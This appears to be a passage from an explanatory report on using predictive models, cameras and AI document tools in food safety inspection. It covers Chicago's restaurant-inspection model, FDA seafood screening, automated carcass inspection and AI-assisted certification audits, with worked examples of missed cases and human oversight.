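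To find out whether its overrides help, a department needs to inspect some of the restaurants that inspectors dropped. It could ask for a short reason with each override, then send someone to a random half of the dropped restaurants. After a few months it would know which reasons were worth acting on. Boston had no such check, so its researchers could only guess at the condition of the restaurants that inspectors skipped.

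### What Chicago's model had learned

An inspector may also have good reason to distrust the ranking itself. Chicago's health department began using a model in January 2015 to help schedule routine visits to more than 15,000 food businesses. The director of food protection wrote the schedule, considering the model's scores along with other knowledge. The city published the code and data, which let outsiders discover what the model had learned.

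The model used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. The city trained it on 17,075 inspections and tested it on 1,637 more from September and October 2014. In the test, restaurants with critical violations came up 7.4 days earlier on average than under the real schedule, and 69 percent came up in the first half of the visits. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) point out in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* that this was a simulation. The city rearranged the dates of past inspections and assumed that a restaurant with a warm fridge in late October would also have had one in early September. But some violations varied with the season, and temperature violations were more common in summer.

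They also found that the strongest predictor was the inspector. The city had put inspectors into six groups named after colours to protect their identities. The purple group recorded critical violations in 41 percent of its inspections and the brown group in 2.4 percent. In the model, a link to the purple group multiplied the odds of a critical violation by 4.7, while a critical violation at the restaurant's last inspection multiplied them by 1.5. A clean restaurant could therefore rank above one with a recent critical violation because of who inspected it. Kannan and colleagues think the factor refers to the inspector who made the previous visit, while Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, think it refers to the one making the current visit.

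Singh and colleagues compared inspections of restaurants that more than one group had visited, and concluded that the inspectors themselves caused the difference, not that the purple group worked in dirtier parts of the city. Because each inspector covered only some areas, the model's schedule would have favoured areas with strict inspectors. Inspectors following the real schedule found critical violations at about the same speed everywhere. With the model's schedule, they would have found them sooner than average in four of the city's nine regions and at least ten days later than average in two.

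Removing the inspector groups from the model and retraining it did not solve the problem, because other factors were correlated with the groups. Singh and colleagues found it simpler and more effective to keep the original model but use it only to reorder each group's own visits. This nearly removed the gap between regions while keeping some of the gain in speed. It would also be easier to carry out, since a schedule that puts all the purple group's visits first leaves those inspectors idle later.

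Nobody has shown that the model made inspections more effective in practice. Kannan and colleagues found that violation rates rose after 2015 in both routine and complaint inspections. If inspectors had been catching problems earlier, complaint inspections should have found fewer violations. City staff said changes to the inspection programme could explain the rise. In 2018 Chicago adopted a new food code with different categories of violation, so the model's original training data no longer matched the rules.

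Inspection results also depend on the inspector's schedule and previous visit. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports that inspectors found fewer violations as the day went on and rushed when they had to work late. They looked harder after a visit that had turned up more violations than usual. A model trained on such records may learn that a restaurant is clean when its inspector was tired and missed violations.

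### Premises left off the list

A manager who approves a ranked list makes no judgement about the premises left off it, just as no one judges the birds that a camera doesn't flag. If an authority eventually visits every restaurant, as Chicago aimed to, a low score only delays the inspection. In Boston, inspectors reached fewer than half the restaurants they were supposed to, so a low rank could mean no visit at all.

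Suppose a city has 5,000 food premises, of which 500 have serious problems, and can inspect 1,000 a year. It inspects the 1,000 that the model ranks highest, and 300 of them have serious problems. That 30 percent is three times the rate expected from random selection, so the model looks successful. The other 200 premises with serious problems stay open, and that year's inspection results don't reveal them because no one inspected them.

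The same gap makes success rates hard to compare. Kannan and colleagues report that 52.3 percent of the inspections FINDER prompted in Chicago over about four months found violations, compared with 22.7 percent of routine inspections. But FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, while the routine programme carried out 9,495. A method that chooses a few obvious cases can have a high success rate and still miss most of the problems in a city.

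Retraining can make the gap permanent. If the model gives home bakeries low scores, inspectors rarely visit them and so rarely record violations there. The next version learns from those records that home bakeries rarely have violations.

Random inspections can break this circle. In the invented city, the manager could replace the bottom 100 visits on the list with visits to premises chosen at random from the 4,000 not on it. About 5 percent of those premises are bad, so the random visits would find about five problems. If the visits they replaced would have found 20, inspectors would find about 15 fewer problems in the first year.

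In return, the manager gets an estimate of how many bad premises the model misses. Five problems in 100 visits suggest about 200 bad premises among the 4,000, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 450 because of chance. That range is wide, but the manager could not have got any estimate from the model's own list. If three of the five were home bakeries, the manager would also know where to look next. Several years of random visits would narrow the range and provide examples for the next model of places that the old one left out.

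Premises for random inspection must be chosen by an actual lottery, because inspectors left to choose will probably pick ones that are nearby or already look suspicious. Inspectors also shouldn't know which visits came from the lottery, since they may look less carefully at a place that nobody has flagged.

### Seafood at American ports

The same problem arises when the FDA screens imported seafood. In 2019 the agency announced a pilot of AI for imported food, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence and Food Safety*. By July 2026 it was using AI tools to predict which seafood shipments would break US law, according to remarks by Donald Prater, the FDA's deputy commissioner for food, reported in National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026). Prater said the tools could make inspection significantly more efficient,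 but the article's account of his remarks includes no results from the seafood work.

The FDA tested its wider import models by comparing their predictions with the results of ordinary sampling. A similar trial for seafood should report what share of flagged shipments violate FDA requirements and what share of all violating shipments the model flags.

These two figures can give very different impressions. Suppose 10,000 seafood shipments arrive, 400 of them break the rules, and officers can examine 500. If they chose at random, they would find about 20 bad shipments. If they follow a model and find 60, their success rate triples, but 340 bad shipments still get through.

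A person still decides whether to hold a shipment. Under US law, the FDA can detain food that appears to break the rules, and the importer can submit evidence before the agency releases or refuses it. The model mainly affects the earlier choice of which shipments to examine. An officer who knows that a supplier has just changed its processing plant can still pick a container with a low score. But if nobody examines a shipment, there will usually be no test result to justify holding it.

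Once staff follow a model, ordinary sampling stops being an independent test of it, because the model influences which shipments they sample. The FDA would need to keep choosing some seafood shipments at random to know whether the model was still working, for example after exporters switched to a different antibiotic.

Random selection may be hard to defend when staff are scarce. Most shipments chosen this way will be fine, and a port manager with too few officers may see examining them as a waste of time. In 2025, after many of its employees left, the FDA's food programme began moving routine domestic inspections to the states, while keeping foreign and high-risk inspections.

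## Examining carcasses in abattoirs

Port officers choose which containers to open, but meat inspectors are generally supposed to look at every carcass. The law calls this post-mortem inspection, and it takes place on the slaughter line. By the time a pig reaches the inspectors, workers have bled it, removed its hair and taken out its organs. The inspectors look at the skin, the body cavity and the organs for abscesses, inflammation, tumours and smears of faeces. They pass most carcasses, have dirty or damaged parts trimmed off others, and send doubtful ones to a side rail for the official veterinarian.

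Inspectors used to cut into lymph nodes and feel organs for lumps much more often. The EU has been reducing this handling because hands and knives can carry bacteria from one carcass to the next. In November 2025, the European Commission (2025) ended the routine palpation of two groups of lymph nodes in cattle. A camera cannot cut or feel, so each change like this brings the inspector's job closer to one that a camera could do.

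Camera inspection would also have the main weakness of human inspection, because *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* leave no visible mark on a chicken. Even software that matched the best inspector would miss them. According to *Assessment of low pathogenic avian influenza virus transmission via raw poultry meat*, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that visual inspection cannot detect the main hazards in poultry meat.

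### From picture to verdict

Much of the recent work on pigs comes from Denmark. *Cameras and AI to enhance the meat inspection process*, by Lund, Dam and colleagues, describes a system that checks for faecal contamination just before the carcass reaches the inspectors. Four towers beside the line hold three cameras each. The cameras record in colour and near-infrared and take 24 pictures of each half-carcass.

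A neural network trained on pictures that people labelled then scores the images for contamination. If a score passes a set threshold, the system flags the carcass. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pig carcass AI vision checker*, a commercial version with 18 cameras, shows the detection on a monitor. An operator looks at that place on the carcass and decides what to do.

Each step can fail separately. A fold of skin may hide the dirt from every camera, or the network may score it too low. The system may also assign the flag to the carcass on the next hook, so that the dirty carcass moves on while the inspector examines a clean one.

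Poultry systems have to work faster. In *VetInspector*, Majewski, Fagertun and colleagues (2025) describe a camera system that examines every broiler chicken and can assign several reasons for condemning a bird. The researchers hope it will make standards consistent across abattoirs, which would help vets compare farms. Three of the five researchers work for IHFood, a Danish technology company.

### Who must look at the carcass

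In the EU, Regulation 2017/625, the main law on official controls, makes the vet responsible for post-mortem inspection. The vet may, with safeguards, assign it to assistants called official auxiliaries. Regulation 2019/627 requires officials to inspect all carcasses and organs, normally without delay after slaughter. The line must also be slow enough, and have enough inspectors, for proper inspection. Britain kept both regulations when it left the EU, and the Food Standards Agency says an auxiliary inspects every bird in British poultry plants.

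Poultry is an exception, because the authorities may let officials inspect only a representative sample of each flock if the abattoir has a long record of compliance and its system for finding and separating abnormal birds satisfies the vet. The regulation does not require this system to consist of people. On a plain reading, a camera could do the sorting, and most of the birds would reach the shops without an official looking at them.

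American law is stricter on this point, because federal statutes require government inspectors to examine every carcass. In the 1990s the US Department of Agriculture tried having plant employees sort the carcasses while inspectors supervised them. A federal appeals court ruled against this in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000), because the inspectors were observing the employees rather than examining the carcasses themselves. Under the poultry system that the department introduced in 2014, plant employees sort the birds first, but a federal inspector still looks at each one. On the court's reasoning, a camera could help the employees but probably could not replace the inspector.

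A spring 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/627* would let authorities use AI data to "supplement or support" post-mortem inspections and their outcomes. The abattoir would first have to validate the system to the authority's satisfaction, and the member state would have to report the results to the Commission and the other member states before routine use. According to Europalov's *Tilrettelegging for inspeksjoner i slakterier med lav kapasitet og viltbearbeidingsanlegg* (2026), a committee of member-state representatives has approved a later draft, which describes the technology as a supplementary tool. In its *Høringssvar om ændring af Kommissionens delegerede forordning (EU) 2019/624* (2026), the Danish farming and food industry organisation Landbrug & Fødevarer welcomes the change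 and interprets it as covering abattoirs of every size.

The EU is about to state explicitly that authorities may use cameras as an aid, but the draft does not let software pass or condemn a pig in place of an official. The draft's weak point is validation, because an abattoir loses money on every carcass that officials reject and so has little reason to look hard for diseased animals that its camera missed. To be satisfied that a camera works, an authority should ask to see those cases as well as an accuracy figure.

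### What the comparisons with inspectors show

Comparing a camera's findings with an inspector's is an imperfect test because inspectors are themselves inconsistent. Bonde, Toft and colleagues (2010) estimated that routine inspection of Danish pigs caught 92 percent of respiratory conditions but only 49 percent of heart conditions (plausible range 38 to 71 percent). Specificity, the share of unaffected pigs correctly identified as unaffected, was 98 or 99 percent. Other Danish researchers compared routine inspection with systematic health monitoring and found kappa values from 0.29 to 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

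An Italian trial suggests that method and training explain some of this variation. In *Development and test of a visual-only meat inspection system for heavy pigs*, vets who only looked at the carcass found lesions in 52 percent of pigs, while vets who also cut and felt it found them in 42 percent. The second group had not been trained to classify lesions, and handling the carcass probably left them less time to look at it.

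Many camera studies ask vets to score photographs rather than carcasses on the line. The 2025 study *Cross-species AI* did this with 229 lamb lungs and a network that had learned to recognise pneumonia in pigs. Five vets judged each photograph as healthy or diseased. Against their judgements, the network had a sensitivity of 87 to 88 percent, a specificity of 88 to 91 percent and a kappa between 0.65 and 0.71, which is impressive for a network trained on another species. The reference standard was a vet's opinion of the same photograph, so the study could not count disease that was not visible in the photographs.

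For pigs, the review *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs* collects results from several camera systems:

| What the system looked for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Pleurisy (inflamed lung lining) | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Pericarditis (inflamed heart lining) | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Milk spots (liver scars from worms) | 77.3% | 86.4% |
| Pneumonia-like lesions under 2% of the lung surface | 81.3% | 99.4% |
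| Larger pneumonia-like lesions | 100% | 99.4% |

The pericarditis figure can't fairly be compared with the much worse 49 percent for inspectors' detection of heart conditions, because the figures come from separate studies of different conditions in different pigs. A camera system may also perform less well on a moving line than on selected pictures. *Opportunities for Regulatory Authorities to Assess Animal-Based Measures at the Slaughterhouse*, a 2023 review, found few studies that compared a system with an inspector working in real time. People's judgements also differ between photographs and the abattoir. In one small comparison of pigs' tails, assessments from photographs matched those made in the abattoir for 188 of 218 tails, or 86 percent.

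The Danish researchers used real inspections without assuming the inspector was correct. *Automated Detection* (2026) compared three neural networks with meat inspectors on chronic pleurisy, using 85,413 assessments of pig carcasses over 15 days. Nobody re-examined all the carcasses to find the truth, so the researchers estimated it from the pattern of agreement, using a statistical method called latent class modelling.

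Each day gives four counts: carcasses marked by both the camera and the inspector, by only the camera, by only the inspector, and by neither. Because the four add up to the day's total, only three are independent. There are five unknowns, the sensitivity and specificity of each checker and the true prevalence that day, so one day is not enough to estimate them. Fifteen days give 45 independent counts. If each checker's sensitivity and specificity stay constant, only the prevalence changes from day to day, and there are 19 unknowns. A computer can then search for the values that best fit the counts.

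The method depends on prevalence varying between days and, in its basic form, on the two checkers making their mistakes independently. If both tend to miss the same faint scars, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. The method also cannot reveal a kind of lesion that neither checker ever detects.

*Use of Computer Vision Systems in Meat Inspection* (2026) concludes from the contamination work that cameras are good at finding dirty carcasses and inspectors are good at ruling out false alarms, which supports pairing them. But the people reporting these results have a stake in them. *Validation of Computer Vision Systems for Detecting Meat Inspection Findings* (Alban, Lund and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation of the method, lists affiliations that include the Danish Agriculture & Food Council, an industry body, for Alban and the Danish Technological Institute,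 which offers the 18-camera checker, for Lund. Detecting chronic pleurisy is also mainly useful for telling farmers about the health of their pigs, and good results for it are little evidence that cameras can detect rarer conditions that would make meat unfit to eat.

### Two checkers and 10,000 carcasses

A hypothetical batch of 10,000 carcasses, of which 50 (0.5 percent) are diseased, shows how pairing an inspector with an AI can help. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 97 percent, the AI flags 346 carcasses, about 47 of them diseased and 299 healthy. It misses an average of 2.5 diseased carcasses, while an inspector working alone with a sensitivity of 80 percent would miss ten.

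How many of the AI's 2.5 misses the inspector catches depends on how many unflagged carcasses he looks at. Let sAI and sH be the sensitivities of the AI and the human, and let r be the share of the AI's "clear" verdicts that he accepts without looking. The share of diseased carcasses that both miss is:

(1 − sAI) × [1 − sH(1 − r)]

The first part is the share of diseased carcasses that the AI misses. The inspector looks at a fraction 1 − r of those and finds a fraction sH of the ones he looks at, so the second part is the share that he misses too. If he looks at every carcass, r is 0 and together they miss 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent, of the 50 diseased carcasses, which is 0.5 of a carcass. If he accepts nine in ten clear verdicts without looking, r is 0.9 and they miss 0.05 × 0.92, or 4.6 percent, which is 2.3 carcasses. The AI alone would miss 2.5, so at r = 0.9 the inspector catches only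 0.2 of the 2.5 carcasses that the AI misses.

The formula assumes that the inspector and the AI err independently, meaning that the inspector is as likely to spot a diseased carcass the AI missed as any other diseased carcass. This is probably too optimistic. A small abscess in a dark fold is hard for both to detect, and a network trained on inspectors' labels may have learned to miss what they miss. If the inspector finds only 30 percent of the diseased carcasses that the AI misses, examining every carcass leaves 1.75 diseased carcasses undetected, more than three times the original estimate.

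It also assumes that the inspector recognises every diseased carcass the AI flags. But about six in seven flags are false, so he may come to dismiss some true ones too. If he dismisses one in ten of the true flags, he passes about 4.75 diseased carcasses, nearly twice as many as the AI misses. An abattoir that studies only the AI's misses could therefore overlook the larger source of error.

### What fits into half a second

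The time available makes it hard to keep r at zero. EU and British law set no numerical limit on line speed and require only that inspection be possible. The United States sets numerical limits but has let some plants exceed them.

| Line | Speed | Time per carcass |
|---|---|---|
| US chickens, standard ceiling since 2014 | 140 a minute | 0.43 seconds |
| US chickens, some plants with waivers | 175 a minute | 0.34 seconds |
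| US pigs, standard ceiling | 1,106 an hour | 3.3 seconds |
| Heavy pigs in the Italian trial | 380 an hour | 9.5 seconds |

Three seconds can be enough to examine one part of a pig, because several inspectors may share the work on a line, with one looking at heads and another at organs. In 0.43 seconds, an inspector can look at perhaps one or two points on a bird. That is enough to notice that it is the wrong colour or badly swollen, but not to turn it over, look into the cavity, or compare a screen's explanation with what they see. The European Food Safety Authority wrote in its opinion on poultry that at high speed "only, at best, a sample of the birds can be thoroughly examined".

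If an inspector checks only the carcasses that the AI flags and a sample of the rest, he has more time for each, but he and the AI can miss more diseased birds than if he looked hurriedly at every carcass. Suppose the 10,000 carcasses are chickens that pass at 140 a minute, which takes about 71 minutes. If the inspector examines the 346 flagged birds and one in ten of the others, he has about 1,311 birds to look at and 3.3 seconds for each. His sensitivity should improve, but even if it reached 100 percent, he and the AI would still miss 2.25 diseased birds on average, because he never looks at most of the birds that the AI clears. A hurried look at every bird would cut the misses to 1.5 with a sensitivity of only 40 percent, provided that he really is looking.

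A flagged bird arrives about every 12 seconds on average, but deciding whether it is diseased takes care. The abattoir could divert flagged birds to a side rail, where a second inspector could examine them without having to keep up with the line. The first inspector would keep watching the line, ideally without seeing the flags, so that the AI could not influence his judgement. The cost of a second salary helps to explain why a monitor beside the line is a more attractive product.

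### Six months in the shadows

Participants in the FSA Science Council's workshop wanted trials of six months or more before an abattoir relied on such a system. Human inspectors would shadow and review the AI's decisions across varied carcasses and working conditions. The participants also proposed a "two in a box" arrangement, with AI and inspector working as a pair, and a staged rollout in which the AI gains autonomy as it meets preset targets.

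A shadow trial needs a more accurate reference than the inspector on duty. In the illustrative example, an inspector with 80 percent sensitivity misses ten diseased carcasses, and the AI flags nine or ten of these on average if the two err independently. A trial that treated the inspector as correct would record these detections as false alarms. A better trial would send every carcass on which the two disagree to another vet for a slow examination, along with a random sample of those that both passed. The inspector should also give his verdict before seeing the AI's, but the phrase "shadowed and reviewed" leaves unclear whether he would.

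A trial could also measure how consistent each vet's own judgements are. In *Evaluating remote post-mortem veterinary meat inspections on pig carcasses*, Almqvist, Berg and colleagues (2023) had two official vets inspect 400 pigs, one on site and the other by video. Three to six months later, the same vets judged the recordings again. Repeating the judgements helps to separate a problem with the technology from ordinary disagreement between vets.

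Six months would cover a range of farms and some seasonal change, but it is too short to test the AI on many cases of a rare disease. Suppose an abattoir kills 8,000 pigs a day, five days a week, and one pig in 100,000 has a particular condition. There would be about ten cases in six months. If the AI found all ten, the abattoir could be 95 percent confident only that the AI's sensitivity was above 74 percent. To show a sensitivity above 95 percent, the AI would have to find 59 cases without missing one, and that many cases would take nearly three years to appear. The participants' idea of a central, anonymised library of carcass images would help, because one abattoir could then test its system on rare cases from many others.

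Even after the AI passes the trial, its accuracy may change as a lens gets dirty, the abattoir replaces its lamps, or farmers switch to another breed. The participants wanted continuous monitoring, alerts when key measures moved outside their normal range, independent checks across sites, and revalidation after any material change to the system or its training data. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods* similarly argues that validation at a single plant is not enough.

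The number of carcasses the system flags is the easiest measure to monitor, but it is a poor guide to missed disease. Suppose dirt on the lens cuts the AI's sensitivity from 95 to 80 percent. It now misses ten diseased carcasses in 10,000 instead of 2.5, but flags fall only from about 346 to 339, which is less than the count varies by chance from day to day. A fall in specificity from 97 to 95 percent would add about 200 flags, and staff would soon complain. Ordinary monitoring therefore catches a rise in false alarms but can miss a rise in undetected disease. To detect that, the abattoir has to keep testing the system with known diseased carcasses, or pictures of them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, partly because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

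### Autonomy in stages

The workshop's participants wanted the AI to gain autonomy in stages, but also wanted to reserve some decisions for people. Whether these aims are compatible depends on what the AI is eventually allowed to do. The descriptions of the stages below use the same illustrative 50 diseased carcasses, and assume that errors are independent and that no flags are wrongly dismissed.

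| Stage | What the inspector looks at | Diseased carcasses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Every carcass, without the AI's help | 10 |
| Pair | Every carcass, plus a closer look at flags | 0.5 |
| Sampling | Flags and one in ten of the rest | 2.3 |
| AI alone | Nothing | 2.5 |

The pair does best, and it keeps the decision with a person. At the sampling stage, however, an official decides only about the flagged carcasses, and only the AI checks the rest, about 87 percent of the 10,000. For pigs in the EU and Britain, this would break the rule that officials inspect every carcass. American law also requires an inspector to look at every chicken. For European and British poultry, the exception for well-run plants might allow it.

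There is still a serious case for sampling. In this example it misses fewer than a quarter as many diseased carcasses as the unaided inspector, and abattoirs in many countries are short of vets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/624* (2026), a draft from May 2026, shows that lawmakers are already willing to let vets work partly by video link in small abattoirs. An auxiliary on site would inspect the carcasses and consult the vet by video about anything suspicious. The vet would have to come in person if she still had doubts, but otherwise might attend only once a week.

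A vet who sees only the carcasses that a trained official refers to her relies on the official's selection, much as she would rely on a camera's. But the official looks at every carcass and can report that something seems odd without knowing what it is. A camera with a fixed list of lesions may give a new disease a low score and not refer the carcass to the vet.

A workable compromise is to gradually extend the AI's autonomy, but only to decisions whose errors a person can correct. After a successful trial, the AI could divert a carcass, order another wash or stop the line without asking anyone. If it was wrong, a person could put the carcass back after a short delay. Officials would still decide whether to clear each carcass, a decision the law reserves to them, since a wrong clearance sends diseased meat to the cutting room and nobody is likely to notice.

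If a government wants to go further and let the AI clear pigs, it should change the law openly and decide how many misses it will accept. The danger is that abattoirs will reach the same point without a change in the law, through the automation creep the workshop warned about. The inspector would still stand in the same place, the monitor would show green most of the time, and r would rise from 0 towards 0.9 while the official record still showed an inspection of every pig.

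## Reading records for certification and at the border

A meat inspector can look at the carcass, but a food auditor mostly has to judge what happened weeks or months before the visit. Much of the evidence is in written records, such as cooking logs, cleaning schedules, laboratory results and training records. If software summarizes those records first, the auditor may end up judging the factory from the summary.

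### How a factory gets its certificate

A scheme owner writes the rules, a certification body audits the factory and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. Two of the best-known schemes are BRCGS, which grew out of a standard for suppliers to British retailers, and FSSC 22000, owned by the foundation FSSC. BRCGS certification runs under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for certifying products, according to a guidebook from the certification body BSI (2024). FSSC 22000 runs under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the equivalent for management systems. Both standards require that whoever decides on the certificate took no part in the audit.

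In Version 7 of its scheme, FSSC (2026) sets out the process in detail. An audit of a food manufacturer normally lasts at least two days, or a day and a half for some very small firms. The auditor must spend at least half of that time on how the site controls hazards in practice, which includes touring the plant, tracing a product and reading the relevant records. She then gets at least a day to write the report, or half a day after the shortest audits. Each failing goes into the report as a nonconformity, and its grade determines what happens to a factory that already has a certificate:

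| Grade | When the auditor gives it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The system can still do its job | The certification body must approve the factory's plan for putting it right within 28 days |
| Major | The failing affects the system's ability to do its job | The factory must fix it or put temporary controls in place within 28 days, or lose the certificate for a time |
| Critical | Food safety is directly at risk and nobody has acted properly, or the integrity of the certification is at stake | The certification body suspends the certificate within three working days |

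Next, a technical reviewer at the certification body checks that the auditor was qualified and stayed long enough. The reviewer also has to agree with the report, the evidence and the grades. The certification body then decides whether to grant, maintain, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and records who reviewed the audit, who decided, and when. A certificate lasts up to three years, with a full audit every year.

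The reviewer usually hasn't seen the factory and depends on what the auditor wrote. FSSC's (2026) requirements for audit reports therefore list the evidence that each part must contain, and bar empty summaries such as "conformance with the requirements was noted". As with AI-written safety plans, specific detail is a less reliable sign that the auditor looked closely once a language model drafts the report, because the model can add detail about a part of the factory that the auditor inspected too quickly.

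### What certifiers may use AI for

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, published the bulletin *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* in June 2025. It advises certification bodies to validate an AI system before using it, withdraw it if its output looks questionable, manage the risk of over-reliance, and tell the public how they use it. Certification bodies must also notify UKAS when they adopt AI.

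In March 2026 UKAS and its German counterpart, DAkkS, issued a joint bulletin under the same title (UKAS and DAkkS, 2026). They separate AI that gives purely administrative support, AI that advises, and AI that decides, and they rule out the last for the final review and decision. The dividing line is whether the output can affect the verdict. Translating an office email is administrative, but translating a technical document that an auditor will use as evidence is part of the assessment. Both bulletins interpret existing standards and add no new requirements.

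FSSC (2025) went further with binding rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. AI may assist but cannot replace human judgement, oversight or key decisions. Certification bodies must test each system for accuracy and repeatability before using it, keep monitoring it, train staff in its limitations, and tell the factories they certify about it. Version 7 of FSSC's certification scheme also has a section on AI. Auditors may still use Version 6 until 30 April 2027, according to Bureau Veritas, another certification body.

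At least one certifier already uses AI in its accredited work. Kiwa's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our BRCGS conformity assessment services*, an undated public statement, describes a tool that drafts audit reports from data the auditor collects on site. The tool makes no recommendations, and a technical reviewer checks every report for accuracy. But a reviewer who wasn't at the site can check only whether the draft matches the data. The auditor is the one who would notice if the draft misdescribed the factory, and Kiwa's statement doesn't mention whether the auditor has to approve it.

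These rules protect the final decision better than the evidence behind it. UKAS and DAkkS tell certifiers to guard against automation bias wherever AI affects an essential step, but none of the rules specifies which original records a person has to open. A certification body could comply even if a qualified person made every decision from a summary that no one had compared with the factory's records.

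### Four steps from chill log to answer

Some developers want to automate more of the audit than the report. The FSA Science Council's *Workshop Case Study Briefing Document* describes software that would compile all the evidence for an audit and answer the standard's questions, which may number in the hundreds. In the chicken curry factory, one question would be whether each batch met the 5°C chilling limit, and the main evidence would be a paper log of temperatures.

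The software starts with text recognition, which turns a scan of the log into characters. If someone wrote 8.4 in a hurry, the software may read it as 3.4 and a failed batch would appear to pass. This step also discards everything on the page that isn't text. A participant in the workshop warned that AI might accept falsified records at face value, and gave the example of a log in which the pen never changes between shifts. If three shifts kept the log, the ink and handwriting should vary, so a single pen all week suggests that one person filled it in at one sitting. Text recognition leaves only the temperatures, and invented temperatures are usually well within the limits.

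The next step is retrieval, in which the software searches the file for passages that resemble the question and gives them to a language model. It would probably find the chilling procedure, the log and a training record. It can't find pages that nobody scanned, and it could easily miss an engineer's invoice for a "compressor fault", which suggests that the chiller broke down in March but doesn't mention chilling.

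The model then writes an answer based on those passages, perhaps "Staff monitor every batch and all readings were within the limit." Even if each passage is genuine, the answer may claim more than they support. The model may write "all" when the passages cover only 26 of 28 nights, or treat a written procedure as proof that staff follow it.

Finally, rules and classifiers flag apparent failings and missing data, and suggest corrective actions. A rule that flags any reading above 5°C will miss the 8.4°C reading because it now appears as 3.4°C. The auditor has little reason to look at questions without flags, just as an inspector has little reason to look at birds that a camera doesn't flag.

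| Problem | Where it gets through | What the summary shows | What its reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person invents a week of readings | Text recognition | A complete week within the limit | The same pen and handwriting on every shift |
| Two nights' pages never reach the scanner | Retrieval | "All readings were within the limit" | The gap in the dates |
| The software reads 8.4 as 3.4 | Text recognition, then the flagging rule | No failed batches | The real digit, and the blank space where staff should have noted what they did about it |

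AI could also catch fraud that auditors miss, because software can read every record while an auditor has time for only a small selection. It could compare the paper log with the chiller's own electronic record, or detect that the same few temperatures keep recurring. A model that works from images of the pages could compare the handwriting. Aldin Hilbrands, who heads FSSC, complained in an interview published by FSSC that auditors still work as they did twenty years ago and don't look at the available data enough. But the software has to be designed to look for these patterns, and a person still has to find out what they mean. For example, entries all written with the same pen may suggest that a log was filled in at one sitting, but the pen may simply be attached to the clipboard.

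Factories also use AI on their records. One respondent to Ferguson's survey had used it to cut the time spent tabulating daily inspection records from about 20 hours a month to minutes. Gaddam's *AI in Food Safety and GMP Systems* describes mock audits in which AI compares a company's documents with the audit criteria and finds gaps before the auditor does. This helps an honest company, but it also means that one AI may prepare a file to fit the standard and another may confirm that it fits, without anyone checking equipment such as the chiller.

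### What human auditors missed

At the workshop, a participant said two auditors can look at the same factory and reach different conclusions. The FSA Science Council didn't measure how often this happens, but participants used it to argue that AI should have to at least match current results, not be perfect. Two American disasters show how bad current results can be.

In 2008 an auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". *Salmonella* in the company's products then made more than 700 people ill in an outbreak that US health officials linked to nine deaths. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce who hadn't known that peanuts readily carry *Salmonella*. Prosecutors later proved that the company had sent customers false certificates of laboratory tests, and a court sentenced its former head to 28 years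 in prison.

In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96 percent, even though the auditor noted on the front page of the report that the farm used no antimicrobial in its wash water. *Listeria* on the farm's cantaloupes killed 33 people in the outbreak that followed.

Both were scored audits for customers, not certification audits under BRCGS or FSSC 22000, and two disasters can't show how often auditors fail. But they do show that keeping a human auditor is not a safeguard in itself. In Georgia, the auditor was given false evidence and apparently lacked the knowledge to question it. In Colorado, the auditor recorded the crucial fact, but the scoring gave it too little weight.

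Software that read only the peanut company's own file would have accepted the false certificates; to detect them, it would have needed the results directly from the laboratory. At Jensen Farms, software that compared the auditor's note with official advice on washing melons might have flagged the missing antimicrobial. A second person who read only the score would have learned nothing useful in either case.

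Being on site may matter less than auditors think. Hilbrands estimated that FSSC's scheme had about 2,500 to 3,000 remote audits at the peak of the pandemic, and said that auditors didn't report significantly fewer shortcomings. This is weak evidence, because a remote auditor could report as many shortcomings while finding more in the paperwork and fewer in the facility itself.

### Links, doubts, challenges and samples

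Workshop participants proposed several controls on AI that reads records. The most basic is to link each answer to its source. The link should open an image of the original page at the relevant line, since the extracted text would repeat any digit the software misread. Gaddam would not rely on any output that people can't trace to its source. Links can't reveal a missing page, so the software also needs a list of what the file should contain, such as one log page for each of 28 nights.

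Participants also wanted the AI to state how confident it is, and to defer to a person where the standard leaves room for interpretation. An auditor can use the confidence scores to decide where to look first, but not to judge whether a record is true. Software may report 99 percent confidence that a log reads 3.4 when the supervisor made the number up, and it will give a neatly typed forgery a higher score than an accurate record in messy handwriting.

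Users should be able to challenge an answer, and one participant wanted the system to log "how often and by whom" they do so. A low count is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Also, a factory will challenge the AI for reporting a failing that doesn't exist, but has no reason to point out one that the AI missed. The workshop notes suggest retraining the system on such feedback. If most of it comes from factories, retraining could gradually make the AI more lenient.

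This is one reason to check samples by hand even when nothing looks wrong, as participants in the discussion of ports recommended. If the AI answers 250 questions and marks 30 answers as uncertain, the auditor could check the sources for those 30 and for 20 others chosen at random. At five minutes each, this would take a little over four hours, about half of the reporting day that FSSC requires. Checking all 250 would take about 21 hours.

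If 11 of the 220 confident answers are wrong, her sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one error, which is poor protection for this one factory. But over ten similar audits, the certification body would check 200 confident answers and find about ten errors, enough to estimate that one in twenty is wrong.

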